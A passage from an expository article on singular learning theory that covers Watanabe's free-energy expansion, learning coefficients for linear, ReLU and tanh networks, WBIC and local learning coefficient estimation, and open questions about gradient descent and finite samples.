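- The parameter set is compact, meaning closed and bounded, so that finitely many charts cover it.
- The expected loss is analytic in w, as Hironaka's theorem requires, and so is the log density ratio, which has to be divisible by u^k.
- The log density ratio has relatively finite variance.

Watanabe relaxes the second assumption slightly by allowing K to be an analytic function times a positive factor that is not analytic. Normal priors violate the first assumption as stated because they put mass on an unbounded set, but Watanabe uses them for the networks in his 2026 paper.

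The variance condition holds whenever the truth is realizable, and also if it is regular but not realizable. In the realizable case, K is the integral of q(f + exp(−f) − 1). The bracket is close to f²/2 when f is small, so the mean of f controls its second moment. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) checks every hypothesis for a family of polynomial networks with Gaussian output noise. The second moment there is exactly K(2 + K), and K is bounded on a compact set, so the second moment is at most a constant multiple of K.

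In the remaining case, where the truth is both unrealizable and singular, the condition may or may not hold. *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) gives an example where it fails. The data are pairs of independent standard normal variables. The model gives them means a and √(a⁴ − a² + 1), a curve that stays almost at distance 1 from the true means (0,0) when a is small. The excess loss is a⁴/2, but the second moment of f is of order a², so no constant multiple of the excess loss bounds the second moment near a = 0. The exponent contains a signal term n a⁴/2 and a noise term of order √n a, and both are of order n^(1/3) when a is about n^(−1/6). The free energy therefore falls by a random amount of order n^(1/3), which grows faster than log n.

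In this example the expected loss of the predictive distribution differs from L(w_0) by a multiple of n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n. It also approaches L(w_0) from below, because an average of distributions along the curve lies closer to the truth than any one of them.

The condition also fails when two different distributions in the model approximate the truth equally well, because the log ratio of their densities then has mean zero but a positive second moment. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) study this case in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*. Their example fits a single sigmoid, σ(ax + b), to a regression function that rises, stays flat and falls again symmetrically. The sigmoid can follow the rise or the fall but not both, so there are two optimal values of (a, b), which are (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71).

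On any given sample, the losses nL_n at the two optima differ by a random amount of order √n, and the integral favours the smaller. For finitely many such distributions, the average free energy becomes

E[F_n] = nL(w_0) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1).

Here μ measures how far the best of the competing optima is expected to fall below the average. The numbers λ̂ and m̂ are averages of the local values, weighted by the probability that each optimum is the best. Some unrealizable singular problems thus have known expansions, but there is no general theory of such problems.

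### Non-analytic networks

The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative inputs by zero, has a kink at the origin, so Hironaka's theorem doesn't apply to networks built from it in the way the proof requires. The upper bound from Jensen's inequality needs no analyticity, however. In *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) start from that bound and restrict the integral to a neighbourhood of suitable optimal parameters. They consider a true network contained in a larger one and obtain

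E[F_n] ≤ nS + λ_ReLU log n + C.

If the inputs are bounded or non-negative, λ_ReLU is half the number of parameters in the true network. For general inputs, it has an extra term that grows with the width of the larger network's first hidden layer. The bound on the coefficient does not grow with the number of surplus layers in either case. There is no matching lower bound, so the result does not determine λ or m exactly. The corresponding bound on the generalization error, λ_ReLU/n, again assumes that an asymptotic expansion exists.

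*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) contains a theorem on the local learning coefficient that assumes an analytic loss. Its tests on small ReLU networks, whose loss is generally not analytic, did not clearly support the theorem's conclusion. Because ReLU is so common in practice, the analyticity assumption is a more serious restriction than compactness.

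### Jeffreys' prior removes the advantage

Jeffreys' prior vanishes at the singular points, which can raise λ. For the tanh network with a true function of zero, this prior is proportional to |a||b|³ near the origin. Since K behaves like a²b², the ratios (h+1)/(2k) become (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for a and (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for b. The smaller ratio is 1, so λ rises from 1/2 to d/2 = 1 and m falls from 2 to 1. At n = 10,000 the penalty is again 9.21.

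The general bound λ ≥ d/2 allows larger values, but in his 2000 paper Watanabe proves that λ = d/2 and m = 1 for networks with one hidden layer and a realizable truth. The free energy then has the same form as BIC. Watanabe considers this useful for model selection, since superfluous hidden units again incur the full penalty, but harmful for prediction. He criticizes the effect on prediction more strongly in his 2024 review, where he says that the prior makes the generalization error far larger and destroys the benefit of a hierarchical structure.

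### From the 1999 paper to the two books

Watanabe (1999) proved the expansion λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*. The proof used the Bernstein-Sato polynomial, and resolution of singularities was the algorithm for computing λ and m. The 2000 paper used both tools in the same way and added the result on Jeffreys' prior. When Watanabe later studied the random F_n rather than its average, the proof itself needed resolution because the standard form depends on it.

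Watanabe (2009) collected the theory in *Algebraic geometry and statistical learning theory*, published by Cambridge University Press. The book has four main formulas:

1. Resolution puts the log likelihood ratio of any model that meets the conditions into the standard form.
2. The free energy has the expansion derived above, with −λ the largest pole of the zeta function and m its order.
3. Training errors predict generalization errors without knowledge of the truth, both for the Bayesian predictive distribution and for a single parameter drawn from the posterior. WAIC comes from these relations.
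4. For maximum likelihood, the expected loss at the estimate exceeds the optimum by as much as the training loss falls below it, to leading order. The amount depends on the maximum of a Gaussian process over the optimal set, and a similar statement holds for the parameter of highest posterior density.

The fourth formula explains why maximum likelihood can do much worse than Bayesian inference in a singular model. Maximum likelihood picks the parameter where the noise is highest, while the posterior averages over the noise.

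*Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (CRC Press, 2018) covers much of the same material in a different order. The 2009 book develops singularity theory, algebraic geometry and empirical processes before turning to learning theory in its sixth chapter, and its singular theory assumes realizability, meaning that the model contains the true distribution. The 2018 book starts from Bayesian statistics, treats regular posteriors first, then posteriors already in normal crossing form, and finally uses resolution of singularities for the general case. It assumes relatively finite variance instead of realizability, so its theory also covers some true distributions outside the model.

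The emphasis also moves from geometry to practice, with chapters on Markov chain Monte Carlo (simulation methods for sampling from the posterior) and on information criteria. One practical question is when WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, stop being interchangeable. In a regression with fixed inputs, for example, WAIC still estimates the relevant prediction loss, but cross-validation does not.

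## What values does λ take, and does the formula describe trained networks?

Exact values of λ are known mainly for linear networks, small mixture models and some networks with one hidden layer. For larger models, there are only bounds and numerical estimates.

### Linear networks

Reduced-rank regression is a linear network with M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs. The model is y = BAx plus normal noise, where A is an H × M matrix and B is an N × H matrix. Suppose the true map from x to y is linear and has rank r, with r at most H. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe found λ for every such case in 2005. If no layer is much wider than the others, then

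λ = [2(H+r)(M+N) − (M−N)² − (H+r)² + δ]/8.

When M + N + H + r is even, δ = 0 and m = 1. When it is odd, δ = 1 and m = 2. The remaining cases all have m = 1:

- If H + r > M + N, then λ = MN/2.
- If N + r > M + H, then λ = (HM + r(N − H))/2.
- If M + r > N + H, then λ = (HN + r(M − H))/2.

Suppose the true rank is zero. If all widths are 1, the model is y = abx, the excess loss is proportional to a²b², and the formula gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. If all widths are 2, the model has eight parameters, so d/2 = 4, but the formula gives λ = 3/2 and m = 1.

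The geometry of the optimal set, which consists of the pairs with BA = 0, explains the second value. Near a typical pair in which both matrices have rank one, this set is smooth and five-dimensional, and the loss curves upward in the other three directions, so the local coefficient is 3/2. Where A is zero and B is invertible, the loss curves upward in four directions, and the local coefficient is 2. The formula implies that no point has a coefficient lower than 3/2.

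Aoyagi extended the result to linear networks of any depth in 2024. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, state the general theorem. If every layer has width h, the true rank is zero and there are L weight matrices, it reduces to

λ = [h²(L+1) + a(L−a)]/(4L),

where a is the remainder when h is divided by L. For h = 10, a single matrix has λ = 50, the regular value. Two matrices have λ = 37.5, and ten or more have λ = 27.5. The number of parameters meanwhile grows from 100 to 1,000 and beyond, so here extra depth makes the model simpler in the sense that matters for the free energy.

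### Nonlinear networks and mixtures

In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and a wide class of analytic activation functions. The bounds apply to non-polynomial activations under a linear independence condition, and to polynomial activations if the true network has no hidden units.

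A network with one input, one output and tanh units computes the sum of the terms a_i tanh(b_i x). Its expansion in powers of x has coefficients proportional to Σ a_i b_i, Σ a_i b_i³, Σ a_i b_i⁵ and so on. If the true function is zero, all of these coefficients must be close to zero for the network to fit it closely. But when the b_i are small, the later coefficients are tiny anyway, so only the first few restrict the parameters.

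Kurumadani turns this into a problem of choosing as many numbers as possible without their sum exceeding the number of input weights on surplus hidden units. The number of output weights limits how many can be chosen. The available numbers are the orders of the activation's non-zero derivatives at zero, which for tanh are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and in this example each can be chosen once. With 100 surplus units the sum can be at most 100, which is exactly the sum of the ten odd numbers from 1 to 19. The bound is half of how many are chosen, so λ is at most 5, although the units have 200 parameters. With one input the bound equals the exact local coefficient, which Aoyagi had already found.

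With several inputs the bound can be too high. For the linear network with all widths 2 it gives 2 instead of 3/2.

An earlier paper, Kurumadani (2024), *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, bounds λ using the smooth points of the optimal set. In one example, the model is a mixture of two binomial distributions, each with two trials, and the truth is a single binomial with success probability 1/2. Near the point where both components equal the truth and have equal shares, a change of variables makes the loss comparable to θ_1² + θ_2⁴, which does not depend on the third parameter, the share. The local value of λ is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, half the 3/2 of a regular model with three parameters.

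A cruder bound uses only the rank d_1 of the Hessian at an optimal point. According to *the hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, the local coefficient lies between d_1/2 and d_1/2 + (d − d_1)/4. The loss can be separated into d_1 squares and a function of the remaining coordinates. That function is never negative and has no second-order terms, so its lowest-order terms are of order four or higher. Each remaining coordinate therefore contributes at most 1/4 on average. For a network with 1,000 parameters and a Hessian of rank 100, λ is between 50 and 275.

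In November 2026 Graziani showed that, for polynomial networks, a singularity in the set of functions a network can represent need not affect λ. Let d' be the number of parameters minus the number of symmetry directions, in which the weights change but the function does not. Suppose that at every real parameter that produces the true function, small changes to the weights can change the function in d' independent directions. Then λ = d'/2 and m = 1, even if the function space crosses itself at the true function, because each parameter lies on only one of the crossing branches and λ depends on the function's behavior near individual parameters. If the number of independent directions drops to r at one of these parameters in the interior of the parameter space, λ is at most (d' + r)/4, which is below d'/2.

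λ can also vary when the set of representable functions has no singular points. The functions that the network y = ba³x³ can represent form a line, but λ is 1/6 when the true function is zero and 1/2 otherwise.

### Estimating λ without resolution

The free energy depends on λ, which depends on the unknown true distribution. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, uses simulation to estimate the free energy without knowing λ. The criterion (WBIC) is the average of nL_n(w) over a tempered posterior, a distribution proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)), where β is the inverse temperature. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and β = 0 gives the prior.

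Let F_n(β) be minus the logarithm of the integral of φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)). Its derivative with respect to β is the average of nL_n over the tempered posterior. For large n, replacing n by nβ in the penalty term suggests

F_n(β) ≈ nβL_n(w_0) + λ log(nβ),

and the derivative of the right-hand side is nL_n(w_0) + λ/β. With β = 1/log n, this equals nL_n(w_0) + λ log n. Differentiating an approximation is not a proof, so Watanabe evaluates the average directly in resolved coordinates. The result is

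WBIC = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n + U_n √((λ log n)/2) + O_p(1),

where U_n has mean zero and, in the realizable case, variance below one. For λ = 10 and n = 10,000 the penalty is 92, and the random term has a standard deviation of at most 6.8. WBIC also misses the log log n term when m exceeds one. In exchange, it needs a simulation at only one temperature.

Averages at two temperatures also yield λ itself. Their difference, divided by the difference between the two values of 1/β, converges to λ, because nL_n(w_0) cancels. Watanabe tried this on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3, using 100 data sets of 500 observations each:

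| Hidden units | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d/2 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| Exact λ | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Average estimate | 5.50 | 9.93 | 13.44 | 14.69 | 15.74 | 16.53 |
| Standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

The largest average error is below 3 per cent. Watanabe attributes the errors to terms of lower order than log n, including log log n where m = 2. Selecting the rank with WBIC gave the true rank in all 100 data sets.

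### The local estimator and its tests

In a large network nobody can sample the whole posterior, since the sampler would have to find every important region. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate the local learning coefficient around one trained parameter w*. They multiply the tempered posterior by exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), which holds the samples near w*, and compute

λ̂(w*) = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

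This estimate is WBIC rearranged, with the loss at w* subtracted. It is small if random movements around w* barely raise the loss. Lau and colleagues sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which follows the gradient on a small batch of data and adds random noise at each step. Using batches makes the computation feasible but removes the guarantee that the samples come from the right distribution. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the Gaussian factor yields the true local coefficient for a suitable γ.

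The main test uses deep linear networks, because Aoyagi's theorem gives their exact λ. The experiments covered 545 random networks in six size groups, from about 1,000 to about 100 million parameters. The largest group contained 54 networks with 2 to 40 hidden layers, widths between 500 and 3,000, and a million data points each. The estimates follow the exact values across the whole range, including when w* first had to be found by training. Lau and colleagues plot the relative errors but don't give a summary figure.

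One weakness of the test is that it compares exact values of the global coefficient with estimates local to one random optimum, and nobody has proved that the two agree there. The step size also needed separate tuning for each size group. Steps that are too small cause underestimates, and steps that are too large can make the sampler diverge, which ended some runs.

For nonlinear networks the evidence is indirect. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared the estimator with a slower full-gradient sampler on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The two agreed closely for data sets of 100 to 100,000 points. Furman and Lau also rescaled adjacent layers over eight orders of magnitude without changing the function. The estimate stayed the same after they adjusted the sampler's step sizes to match. Both tests check consistency, and they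 accept that the estimator's accuracy on nonlinear networks remains unproven until mathematicians derive more exact values.

### How regions of parameter space compete

The marginal likelihood is an integral over parameters, so it is a sum of integrals over regions of parameter space. Each region contributes exp(−F), where F is the region's free energy. This is approximately nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n, where w* is the best parameter in the region. The region with the lowest free energy dominates the sum, so F_n is roughly the minimum of these free energies, and the posterior concentrates in that region.

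Suppose one region has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 5, while another has no excess loss and λ = 20. Without the loss they share, their free energies are 0.01n + 5 log n and 20 log n. These are equal when 0.01n = 15 log n, at about n = 14,400.

| n | Simple region | Accurate region |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.6 | 170.3 |
| 14,400 | 191.9 | 191.5 |
| 20,000 | 249.5 | 198.1 |

With 5,000 observations, nearly all of the posterior is in the simple region, even though the accurate region contains a better solution. By 20,000, nearly all of it has moved to the accurate region. Near the crossover, each observation changes the free energy difference between the regions by about 0.009, so the odds go from 20 to 1 for the simple region to 20 to 1 for the accurate one within about 700 observations.

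On a single sample, noise moves the crossover. If the truth is realizable, the difference in total loss between the regions has a standard deviation of about √(2 × 0.01 × 14,400), or 17, which can shift the crossover by roughly 1,900 observations. The formula also omits bounded terms, and each unit of difference between them moves the crossover by about 110 observations.

Physicists and machine learning researchers had already described a similar competition between loss and flatness. Lau and colleagues point out that this earlier work measured flatness by the Laplace approximation's log det H term, which is undefined when the Hessian H has zero eigenvalues.

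### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

Watanabe's theorem describes a posterior distribution, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent. Levine, writing in September 2026, calls the link between the two a central open question. In the worked case, the posterior moves from one region to another because n grows, whereas in a training run the data set is usually fixed and the parameter moves along a path. Gradient descent may never reach the region with the lowest free energy, and the formula does not include the number of training steps.

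Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for small λ has been proved only for Bayesian learning, but they suspect it extends to gradient descent. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 data set. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum all led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss fell to zero in most runs. These results are consistent with their suspicion, but a third factor could explain both trends, and no exact λ is available for ResNet18 to calibrate the estimates.

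In deep linear networks that start from very small weights, training raises the rank of the learned map step by step. Furman and Lau found that the estimated coefficient rises each time the loss drops, the same trade-off as in the worked case. In this example, the steps are visible from the loss curve alone.

A more modest use of λ does not require gradient descent to behave like a posterior. The local coefficient describes the shape of the loss around a parameter, regardless of how training reached it. Kurumadani cites work by Hoogland and colleagues that tracks this coefficient during the training of transformers, the networks behind language models. They used changes in the estimate to divide training into stages, many of which coincided with changes in the model's internal structure and behaviour.

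### Finite samples in high dimension

Dmitry Vaintrob has raised another concern, that the formula's errors may be large at finite n when the dimension is high. For example, let K(w) = 0.001w² + w⁴ with a uniform prior between −1 and 1. The loss is regular, so λ = 1/2, but the quadratic term dominates only when w² is below 0.001, and the posterior is that narrow only for n well above a million. At n = 10,000 the term λ log n is 4.6, while the exact noise-free free energy is 2.4. This gap of 2.2 is harmless in one dimension, but it adds up to about 22,000 in a model with 10,000 such directions.

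The local estimator partly avoids the problem, because it measures the loss at the scale that the tempered posterior reaches. In this example, without noise, it would return about 0.26 at n = 10,000, close to the 1/4 that a pure fourth power would give. This value describes the model at this sample size better than the true λ does. But the estimate is then an effective exponent that changes with n, and Watanabe's limit theorem can no longer be used to tell what the estimate predicts. Lau and colleagues mention a related quantity, the learning capacity, which other researchers define directly at finite n.

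PAC-Bayes bounds hold at every sample size, and work in 2026 has used them to pursue non-asymptotic versions of the theory. They bound the expected loss of a parameter drawn from a chosen distribution, and include a penalty for the Kullback-Leibler divergence from that distribution to the prior. If the chosen distribution is the prior restricted to K(w) ≤ ε, this divergence is exactly −log V(ε). The prior volume that defines λ thus enters the bound directly, and ε does not have to be small enough for the volume law to hold. However, even the sharper bounds of this kind are looser than the asymptotic generalization error of λ/n, because setting ε = 1/n contributes a term of order (λ log n)/n.

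### Which functions have a small λ?

In *My criticism of singular learning theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argued that a preference for small λ doesn't explain why neural networks generalize well on real tasks. The generalization error is about λ/n, but λ depends on the true function. The theory predicts fast learning when the true function has a small λ, but one still has to explain why the functions that matter in practice have a small λ.

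Lau and colleagues concede the point and illustrate it with a model that has one parameter between 0 and 1:

f(x,w) = w⁸f_1(x) + (1 − w⁸)f_2(x).

Here f_1 is the identity function and f_2 is a random lookup table. If the truth is f_2, the excess loss near w = 0 is proportional to w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. If the truth is f_1, the loss is quadratic near w = 1 and λ is 1/2. The lookup table is far more complicated by any ordinary standard, yet this model learns it with one eighth of the error, so λ measures how complicated a function is for a particular model.

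They add that the example is contrived. The weights of a real network define the steps of a computation, much as source code does, instead of blending two ready-made functions. λ in neural networks may therefore track a notion of simplicity that does not depend on the model, but Lau and colleagues leave this to future research.

The results for tanh networks give a partial answer in a simple case. With one input and one output, each hidden unit that the true function requires adds 1 to Kurumadani's bound, while 100 surplus units together add at most 5. Functions that need few hidden units therefore have a small λ even in a very wide network. We cannot tell from the geometry of the loss whether real tasks resemble such functions.
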